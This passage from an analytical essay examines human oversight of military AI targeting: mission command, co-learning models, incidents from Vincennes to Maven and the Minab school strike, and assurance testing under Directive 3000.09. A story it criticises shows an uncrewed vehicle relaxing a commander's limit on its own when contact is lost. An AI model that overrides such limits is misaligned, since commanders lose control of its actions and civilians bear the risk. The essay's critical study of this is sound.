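Wood outlines the approach but reports no experiment. Researchers could test its central claim by asking both handlers and operators who spent the same time in ordinary training to predict which new images a classifier will get wrong. If the handlers' predictions were no better, the case for involving them in the classifier's training would be much weaker.

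### Command instead of control

Meaningful human control generally requires that a person understand what a weapon is doing and have the time and means to intervene. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too restrictive for autonomous machines. Constant supervision slows them down and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. The paper proposes borrowing from mission command, in which commanders state the purpose and limits of an operation and let subordinates decide how to carry it out.

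A fictional story illustrates "meaningful human command". A commander sends an uncrewed vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers her three routes, and she chooses one with partial cover. She tells it to put concealment before speed and to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when she hears of it later.

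The detour is harmless, but the vehicle relaxed a limit on its own authority when it lost contact, and an enemy can cause a loss of contact by jamming. If an armed vehicle treated "ask before firing outside this area" the same way, the limit would fail when the commander most needed it. Designers could separate preferences that a machine may relax, such as journey time, from limits that a monitor enforces whether or not the radio works. Devitt's earlier version of the idea is closer to this. Commanders would set out in advance what a system may do in particular situations, much as patients leave instructions for their future care.

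Hepworth and colleagues conclude from their story and recent advances in AI that machines can follow a commander's intent and use initiative within limits, but a story cannot establish this. They acknowledge that studies of shared understanding measure only the human's understanding, and that there is no agreed definition or measure of the machine's. As a first test, researchers could give a vehicle the same orders worded in many different ways, block its communications at random, and count how often it breaks a limit.

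### Learning from each other

In co-learning, the operator and the system both adapt through working together. The operator learns where the system fails, and engineers use the operator's corrections to improve it. Proponents argue that fixed roles do not suit the operator or the system for long, because battlefield conditions and people's skills change.

In Maathuis and Cools's simulation, the AI's authority depends on the person's trust in it (*T*), their shared awareness of the situation (*S*) and the uncertainty of the environment (σ):

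rate of change of authority = 0.45*T* + 0.35*S* − 0.25σ

Authority is meant to grow with trust and shrink when conditions become uncertain. At the simulation's starting values, with trust (*T*) at 0.40 and shared awareness (*S*) at 0.25, the first two terms add up to about 0.27. Even an uncertainty of 1, nearly three times the value in the simulation, would subtract only 0.25, so authority would still rise slightly. Uncertainty can therefore reduce authority only after trust or shared awareness has fallen, which may be too late.

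Maathuis and Cools applied the model to an invented cyberattack on a coastal city's air defences that could also disrupt hospitals. The model rated the attack proportionate for only 44% of the mission, so the planners would have had to delay, change or abandon it. They present this as evidence that the model is useful. But they chose the numbers themselves, no soldiers took part, and the score is meaningful only if civilian harm and military advantage can be measured on the same scale.

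Evidence from human participants is less favourable. Maathuis and Cools cite a 2025 experiment by van den Bosch and colleagues in which structured co-learning helped people understand their robot partner in a simulated rescue task but did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

A system that learns from an operator can also learn her mistakes. The careful reviewer in the earlier example approved 86 true alarms and 59 false ones. If engineers used all her approvals as examples of real drones, about 41% of the examples would be wrong, and the retrained classifier might assign higher confidence to the objects she had mistaken for drones. Before retraining, engineers would need to confirm the labels with other evidence, such as recovered wreckage or data from a second sensor. They would also have to test the new version, and the operator would have to learn its faults.

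## What happened when such systems were used in war

Volunteers in an experiment lose little if they approve a wrong target, and the experimenter always knows the right answer. In war the consequences are real, but armed forces hold most of the evidence and often keep it secret. The best-documented failures are among the oldest and involve air-defence systems that apply written rules to radar data. These failures show that people can misuse automation even when engineers can inspect every rule it follows.

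### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system whose computers track aircraft by radar and guide missiles to them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, could compare the system's recordings with what the crew had reported at the time.

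According to the recordings, the Airbus was climbing steadily and its transponder was sending a civilian code. Crew members in the ship's control room reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. When the ship fired, the Airbus was at about 12,000 feet and still climbing.

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, he knew Iran had F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and the aircraft did not answer his radio warnings. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role, because crew members who expected an attack made new information fit that expectation. One operator also reported a military transponder code, probably because his equipment was still set to the range of the airfield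 and picked up a different aircraft.

Fogarty's verdict on Aegis was generous, given that the large screens in front of the captain did not display altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read numbers on a small screen and compare them over time, during a gun battle. Fogarty himself recommended giving crews the option of showing altitude on the large screens.

Later accounts add another possible cause. Vincennes and a nearby ship had given the Airbus different track numbers. The computers kept one, and the other was reassigned to an American aircraft that was descending far away. Anyone who asked for the altitude under the old number would have received the American aircraft's altitude instead of the Airbus's.

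The error in this case began with the people, and the computer's data were right, so it does not fit the usual worry about automation bias. It is fair evidence against the idea that a person in the loop always makes a weapon safer. However, Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, so a more automated ship would also have needed a rule for telling a silent airliner from a silent fighter.

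### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, crews of Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, mistakenly shot down two allied aircraft after the batteries' computers had misclassified them.

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot computer compared its flight path with stored criteria and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

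The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found several causes. The Tornado's identification transponder was probably not working. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew could not see the wider picture of friendly flights. The criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered those from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq might have used, so they were broad enough to include a descending jet. The board also found that the Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

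On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, an officer ordered the launchers to readiness while the system was in automatic mode, and the system fired.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, all of which Patriot engaged successfully. Even if the computers had misclassified only two of those flights, two of the 11 objects Patriot fired at would have been friendly aircraft. The board noted that Patriot's operation was largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack, and recommended giving operators more control.

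*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how the Army used Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis. Both systems can fire automatically. According to the study, the Army relied on the automatic mode and taught crews to trust it, while the Navy gave ships' officers more say in how much to automate and trained them to understand the settings. The study concludes that an organisation's habits affect automation bias as much as its equipment does.

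That is plausible, but comparing two services with different missions provides weak evidence. A Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile has less time than most ships' crews. Vincennes was also an Aegis ship, as was the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, a month after the study appeared. Both aviators ejected and survived.

### Lavender in Gaza

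In *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system for selecting people as targets. He interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender was a machine-learning model that scored Gaza's residents on how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, using data such as their phone use and contacts. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

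Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) repeats the two claims about Lavender that have attracted most attention: that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time and that officers acted as a "rubber stamp". Abraham's sources said the 10% figure came from a manual check of several hundred names, after which the army authorised wide use of the lists. They said officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

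At 20 seconds each, one person would need about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts, to check 37,000 names. If 10% of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people did not belong on the list. Checking a target's sex would reveal an error only if the phone's user was a woman. It could not distinguish a fighter from a male civil defence worker or from a man who had been given a fighter's old phone.

The error rate covers only whether a person belonged to an armed group, as judged by the same intelligence service. It does not measure whether the person was at the address when the bomb fell, or who else was there. Several of the officers said the army allowed strikes to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

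The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements. It also denied having a policy of killing people in their homes on a large scale.

These accounts overlap more than they appear to. Software that cross-references sources can also produce a ranked list, and rules can require independent checks even if officers spend only 20 seconds on them. The six officers' accounts largely agree and are serious evidence about practice in their own units, but outsiders cannot tell how common that practice was. Time-stamped records of who opened which files before each approval could settle much of the dispute, but Israel has not released any.

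### Maven from Somalia to Syria

The American counterpart, Project Maven, is better documented, though its operators also keep the most useful records secret. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to detect objects in drone footage with machine-learning models. Google withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over a large part of the work. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines drone, satellite and radar feeds with reports on one display, which staff use to choose, check and assign targets.

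Maven recognised objects with about 60% accuracy in the Pentagon's last public measurements, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Newer models have probably improved on these numbers, but no comparable figures have been published since.

*Maven's dawn* (2026), Namir Shabibi's investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes how Maven contributed to a strike in Syria in 2019. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the village of Barisha, and most surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a farm labourer on his way home from an olive press, lost an arm,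 and his two friends died. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

The model correctly detected a vehicle. It had no information about who was inside, and if Barakat's account is true, neither did the commander. A better detector would have made no difference. It might even do harm, because someone must judge each additional vehicle it points out during a raid in seconds. How long the commander took to decide is not public.

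Airwars and its partner, The Intercept, published the investigation on 18 November 2026. The Intercept titled its version *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The investigation draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who reported that Maven reached Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compares civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia before and after that date. He finds that harm rose and finds no indication that Maven reduced it or made targeting more accurate.

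An increase in civilian harm is good evidence against the claim that Maven greatly and visibly reduced it. It is much weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase, because the war changed in other ways at the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. By US Africa Command's count, strikes then rose from 35 in 2017 to 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. If the danger to civilians from each strike had stayed the same, the 80% increase in strikes from 2017 to 2019 would have raised total harm by 80%.

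Dividing harm by the number of strikes would not settle the question either, because Maven may have made more strikes possible by finding targets faster, and the increase in strikes would then be part of its effect. Investigation and recording of harm may also have improved, which could make harm appear to rise even if the strikes had not become more dangerous. Amnesty International published a detailed investigation of civilian deaths in Somalia in March 2019, and the command admitted its first such deaths a month later.

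The Pentagon classifies which strikes used Maven, and this is the main obstacle to measuring its effect. If researchers had that information, they could compare assisted and unassisted strikes in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. In a before-and-after comparison, they have to treat every strike after December 2017 as if the software had contributed to it. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. That is a reason to expect both more experiments with AI and more harm there, whether or not the experiments caused the harm.

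Officials first linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024. Airwars reports that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said Maven had helped identify targets for attacks on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. Iraq's government said civilian sites were among those hit. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

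### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, one of those strikes destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump has suggested that Iran did it. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* notes that weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

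Counts of the dead differ. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175, while *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gave at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the toll at about 180. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports the most detailed count, which Minab's general prosecutor announced in early April. He listed 156 deaths: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician. A UN fact-finding mission later counted 157. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children.

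Bloomberg has also published the fullest account of the causes, which appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its reporters spoke to anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. But the US military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

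Staff fed that entry into Maven with other possible targets, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. It then passed through the usual reviews by intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's findings, reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. Several checks could have exposed the error.

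| Possible check | What happened |
|---|---|
| An analyst's observation | In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site in a system with no connection to the main database |
| Satellite images | Planners reportedly used images that were seven years old |
| Maven | Some staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence |
| Centcom's civilian-harm team | The team had shrunk from ten people to one and did not review the site |

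NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* attributes the detail about the images to the New York Times and adds that the images did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because a picture that was seven years old in February 2026 would date from about 2019, after the pitch and the painted walls had appeared. The military's images may have been older than reported or too coarse, or someone may have seen the playground and not recognised it. These explanations call for different remedies, and only the Pentagon's report could show which is correct.

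The administration had ordered an overwhelming first strike, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Planners had only days to assess and approve them. With Maven, parts of the work on target lists took staff several minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. No published account gives how long anyone spent on the school.

The cuts to civilian protection made such scrutiny harder. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams helped compile lists of places not to strike, including schools, before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced the teams by about 90% (Michigan Public, 2026). If a specialist needed 15 minutes to compare a target with recent images and local sources, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours. Ten people could finish in a little over three working days, while one person would need more than six weeks.

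In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026), Allam quotes current and former officials who believe the abolished programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. Bloomberg's sources, however, said such a review was routine but not compulsory, and they did not know whether it would have raised doubts about the school. It would have had a good chance of doing so if the reviewers had looked at a current picture, but very little if they had consulted the same database.

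### Whether the database or the AI failed

A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing indicates a fault in its software. People familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the data.

The New Indian Express argues that the record of the Minab site had not been updated after the site changed, and that every later stage relied on that record. Nothing published suggests that software decided to attack the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus thinks a person made the final decision. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a failure of basic targeting standards.

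Fatal targeting errors can happen without AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked the building by mistake, and the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address.

But the database explains only where the error began. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to notice stale information, for reasons that are unclear. People who believe software has checked a record have less reason to check it themselves. Participants in the experiments on automation bias similarly overlooked problems that their computer had not reported. Maven draws on more than 150 kinds of input, so a user could easily assume that an entry on its display had been checked against the rest. If the label came from one old record, the amount of data gave users false confidence in it.

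The speed of a campaign also affects the risk from outdated entries. When staff prepare targets slowly, these entries endanger one building at a time, and somebody may correct an entry before the building is struck. When staff can prepare 1,000 targets in days, all the outdated entries among them endanger buildings at once. If only one entry in 200 were outdated, a list of 1,000 would contain five. Commanders, not the software, are responsible for the order to strike so many targets at once, but they could hardly have given it without some way to prepare the targets in time.

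How much of the selection Maven did is still disputed. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, states that Anthropic's language model Claude was embedded in the system and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Bloomberg's account is vaguer about how the site was recommended. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, has said that AI helps staff to process data while people decide what to attack and when. His statement is compatible with either account, because a person can make the final choice from a list largely written by software. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

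### After Minab

Palantir has since added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or disqualifying facts. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Centcom has also tightened its procedures and uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, mentions dozens of adjustments to Maven and new public data on where civilians are. Some officials and experts still privately consider a repeat likely.

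The new public data are the most promising change because they can contradict the military's records. A program that checks only those records can find conflicting entries, but it cannot find a school missing from all of them. It is unclear whether the system in which the analyst recorded the changes in 2019 now feeds the main database.

These measures add more AI to correct for excessive reliance on AI. This can make sense, because a program can compare 1,000 entries with recent images overnight, which one remaining specialist cannot do. Its value depends on how many bad targets it misses, which the phrase "some anomalies" does not specify. A tester could plant 50 known schools and clinics, labelled as barracks, among 1,000 real targets and count how many the program flags. If it flagged 45, staff would still need to know that it misses one in ten, or they may expect too much of the new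 function, as some of them did of the old system.

The Pentagon does not appear to have released its own findings in the two weeks after the 3 November elections. Officials say the investigation has been nearly complete for several months, but according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, senior officials intended to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the Pentagon also delayed a separate review of the intelligence. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon could postpone that deadline by keeping the investigation open.

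Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having achieved nothing for human rights. Almost everything known about Maven's part in the strike comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may wish to protect their own offices by blaming software, data or budget cuts.

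### A false report about a Chinese ship

According to an intelligence report that circulated across the American military in the spring of 2026, during the same war, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The military prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when somebody discovered that the report was "entirely false". An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources believed that the incident "almost started a war".

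Keating points out that CNN did not establish how the analyst had used AI or how the error came to light. If the analyst asked a chatbot what the ship was carrying and copied the answer, the remedy is to require a source for every claim. If the software misread a genuine cargo list, a reader who checked the list in haste might have made the same mistake. The error may have been found because a second agency routinely compared the report with its own records, which would be a check worth keeping, or only by luck, through a colleague's chance remark.

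Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but the published facts do not show whether the analyst trusted the machine too much, had no time to check, or checked and misunderstood. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts had always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from.

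Unlike the strike on Minab, the operation was one that commanders could call off. Boarding a ship takes hours of preparation, and aircraft can turn back, so there was time for a correction to arrive after the decision but before the harm. When a plan allows it, sending someone to check a doubtful report is much better than firing at what it describes.

### Who takes the blame

After such failures, people tend to focus on the person who gave the last approval. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish developed the idea from civilian accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, operators had to act on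 confusing information from automated systems, and public accounts stressed their mistakes more than the systems' design.

The official account of Vincennes partly fits this pattern. Fogarty traced the error to the crew's perception and found that Aegis had worked as designed, though he also recommended better displays. But the Navy disciplined nobody. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, by contrast, said the Patriot crew had followed their training, and it looked for causes in the classification criteria, the missing communications and the aircraft's transponder.

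Blame for the Minab strike could still fall on the officer who approved the target or on people higher up. The Pentagon's report may name the officer, who may have seen a high-confidence label, had minutes to consider it, and had no access to the analyst's remarks from 2019. Others decided how many targets to hit in a day, how many specialists to keep and which databases to connect. Representative Thomas Massie has tried to place the blame higher up. According to DeCamp, Massie's resolution to impeach Hegseth links the strike to the dismantling of civilian protection.

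Elish's idea does not excuse every operator. An officer who approved a target without looking, despite having time, a second source and the authority to refuse, deserves blame. Blame should depend on what the person could have known and done, which investigators can establish only if they publish how the work was organised. Published accounts of the Chinese ship case single out an analyst who used AI, but do not name whoever supplied the tool, set the deadline, or passed the report on without asking for the source of its claim about the cargo.

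## Testing and approving the combined system

Most of the failures described so far were discovered after people had died. To find such faults earlier, an army has to test the model, rules, monitor and operator together, and decide beforehand how much evidence is enough.

### Linking a claim to evidence

An assurance case is a written argument that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller ones, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. British defence safety standards have long required such arguments, usually called "safety cases". The format lets readers find the particular step they doubt, which is hard to do with a large set of test reports.

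Suppose the depot's engineers claim that, in daylight and clear weather, the post will fire at no more than one in 10,000 of the harmless objects that come within range. They might divide the claim as follows (all figures are invented).

| Part | What it must do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Label at most 2% of harmless objects "quadcopter" with a score of 0.85 or more | Labelled recordings from similar depots |
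| Rules | Recommend firing at no more than 10% of those objects | Inspection of the code, a replay of the classifier's real errors, and a check that units enter their flights in the schedule |
| Operator | Approve no more than 5% of the wrong recommendations | Trials in which crews on normal shifts review errors that got past the classifier and the rules |
| Monitor | Lock the turret in fog or darkness | Tests of the visibility sensor and the lock, including tests with a broken sensor |

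The first three figures multiply to 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. The calculation excludes the monitor, which is meant to keep the post within the conditions for which the other figures hold.

The operator's figure is the most doubtful in this argument. The careful reviewer in the earlier example approved 30% of false alarms. At that rate, the post would fire at six harmless objects in 10,000, even if the classifier and the rules performed as claimed. The case also needs a claim about how many attacks the post stops, because a turret that never fired would satisfy the first claim.

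An assurance case can also become paperwork that defends a decision already made. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, a year after contractors had completed a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the hazard and that the people preparing it had already assumed the aircraft was safe. The obvious protection is a reviewer who has no stake in the answer and has the power to reject the case.

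### Parts that pass separately and fail together

Each team can test its own part honestly and still miss a fault in how the parts work together. The operator's trainers gave her 40 seconds for each decision, and she passed. But the turret's designers do not let it fire at a drone closer than 150 metres, so that debris does not land on the depot. A drone covers that distance in 10 seconds, and the turret needs another 5 seconds to aim. That leaves her 25 seconds to decide, and nobody has tested her at that speed.

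Labels can cause the same trouble. Suppose engineers improve the classifier so that it distinguishes "quadcopter" from "quadcopter with load". The classifier scores better, but the rule layer, which testers checked with the old labels, still matches only the exact word "quadcopter" and recommends nothing when an armed drone arrives. The operator's screen can also cause trouble. If the monitor correctly locks the turret in fog but the screen does not show the lock, the operator may approve a shot and wait for it while the drone flies on.

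Several faults also combined when a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado in 2003. A test with only one of these faults present might well have gone smoothly.

Testers have to run the assembled system with the sort of people who will operate it, on the same screens and at the same hour of a shift as in real operations. They should also deliberately introduce faults, for example by freezing the video, cutting the radio or leaving a friendly flight out of the schedule.

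### How many clean trials are enough

If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and the approximation is good when *p* is small.

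| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

A direct test would therefore need about 30,000 harmless objects, with no wrongful shots, to support the depot's claim. At 40 seconds per object, the test would take 333 hours of an operator's time. If the objects were flown live at 20 a day, it would take more than four years.

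The test is also hard to pass. A post that wrongly fired at exactly one object in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of finishing without a wrongful shot, and one that was ten times better would still fail about a quarter of the time. A single wrongful shot raises the required total to about 47,000 trials. If engineers respond by changing the software, they are testing a new system, and the earlier trials no longer count.

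Testing the parts separately saves people's time, but it takes as many test objects as testing the whole system. Showing that operators approve at most 5% of wrong recommendations takes 60 reviews with no wrong approvals, since 3/60 is 5%. Those 60 cases must be errors that got past both the classifier and the rules. Only 0.2% of harmless objects do that, so collecting 60 takes 60 ÷ 0.002, or 30,000, objects. Testers can run recordings of all 30,000 through the software and show the operators only the 60 that get through, mixed with real drones so that they can't pass by refusing everything.

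Testers learn little about other operators from sixty reviews by one operator. If one operator in ten approves everything towards the end of a shift, testers who try three operators have a 73% chance of selecting none who do this.

The independence of the trials matters as much as their number. A camera can produce 30,000 images from 300 flights, but if the classifier tends to get all 100 images from a flight right or all of them wrong, the test is closer to 300 trials than 30,000, and the limit is one in 100. A supplier who then quotes the number of images overstates the evidence about a hundredfold, even though the number is accurate.

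### Simulation and trials that resemble use

A simulator that takes one second per case can run 30,000 cases in a little over eight hours. It can also simulate events too rare or dangerous to arrange with real aircraft, and repeat one exactly after a change to the software. Simulated trials can be very good evidence for a monitor that enforces limits on height or distance, where the equations come from physics.

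But the upper limit then applies only to the simulated depot. If the programmers left out glare from a low sun, another million runs will not reveal how it affects the classifier. Simulation can also exaggerate a danger, as it probably did with the markings designed to fool learned models. Testers can check a simulator by staging a few hundred of its cases in the real world and comparing the results, though 300 live trials without a failure only rule out failure rates above 1%.

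Simulation may be most useful for finding the hard cases. Suppose it suggests that nearly all wrongful shots involve large birds at dusk, which make up one in 100 harmless objects. Testers could concentrate on these birds, and 300 clean trials would put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate among them, or one in 10,000 of all harmless objects. This cuts the work a hundredfold but assumes that the post doesn't misfire on anything else. An assurance case should state that assumption, since an enemy or a new kind of kite could make it false.

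The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the next case comes from the same mixture as the trials. If a post passes 30,000 trials but only 1,000 of them took place in woodland, the upper limit on its failure rate in woodland is about 3 in 1,000. An enemy who finds a disguise that works will use it every time, so no number of trials against ordinary traffic can bound the failure rate against him. Testing for this needs testers who play the enemy, know the system well and keep trying to beat it. If they fail, that is useful evidence, but it can't be turned into a percentage.

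### What an update does to old evidence

Thirty thousand trials without a failure are evidence about only the version of the software that was tested. If engineers retrain the classifier on last month's recordings, it may misidentify different objects, including some it used to recognise. The operator's experience with the old version then becomes a poorer guide to when the classifier is likely to be wrong.

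Some evidence remains valid after an update. The monitor's test results still count if neither the monitor nor the sensors it relies on have changed, which is why the X-62A team could fly new agents within hours. An inspector does not have to reread unchanged rules if the labels and scores fed into them still mean the same thing. The classifier's performance needs to be measured again, and so does the operator's, because she will see a different mix of errors.

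Testers can replay stored recordings through each new version overnight. This catches many faults with little effort, but the recordings become a weaker test as they are reused. If developers try twenty versions on the same recordings and keep the best, part of its success is luck with those recordings. Testers should withhold some recordings from developers until a version's final test, and keep collecting new ones.

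### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on these questions is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The same is true of the 2023 version. A commander could exercise the required judgement by choosing the area, time and type of target before switching a weapon on. The weapon must keep to the area and time its commander intended, or else stop or request an operator's input.

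The directive's testing requirements are fairly demanding. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must undergo realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, including a search for unexpected behaviour. Trained operators must be able to understand the screens, and the services must certify that operators have had the training. Changes made after a weapon's first operational tests must be tested enough to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible. Larger changes to how the system moves between operating states may require new trials of the whole system.

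The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" and acceptable levels of risk but gives no number like one in 10,000, leaving a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds. Omitting a number is defensible, since a jammer and a missile need different standards, but it lets a weapon comply without anyone outside the Pentagon learning what failure rate its testers accepted. Checking that safety features still work is less demanding than showing that a retrained classifier still meets its old error rate. The directive also calls for proof that engineers can rapidly reprogram a system to correct bad behaviour, which is sensible but makes frequent updates, and therefore frequent re-testing, part of the plan.

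Some autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review before formal development and another before fielding, each requiring approval from three officials. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Broad exemptions apply to these reviews.

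| System | Senior review under the directive |
|---|---|
| Depot turret that fires only when the operator approves a target | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| The same turret firing at drones unless she stops it | No, because supervised defence of a staffed site against urgent attacks by equipment is exempt |
| Uncrewed jet that selects and attacks targets by itself | Yes, twice |
| Jamming device that disables drones without physical force | No, if it is non-lethal and used only against equipment |
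| Software that ranks targets for a staff | Probably not, because the directive covers only weapon systems |

Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The last row is more troubling, because it suggests that the directive's trials would not have applied to Maven, whose recommended targets included the school in Minab. The Air Force's contract announcements call its new uncrewed jets "semi-autonomous". If the term has the directive's meaning there, the jets would not need the senior review as long as an operator selects their targets.

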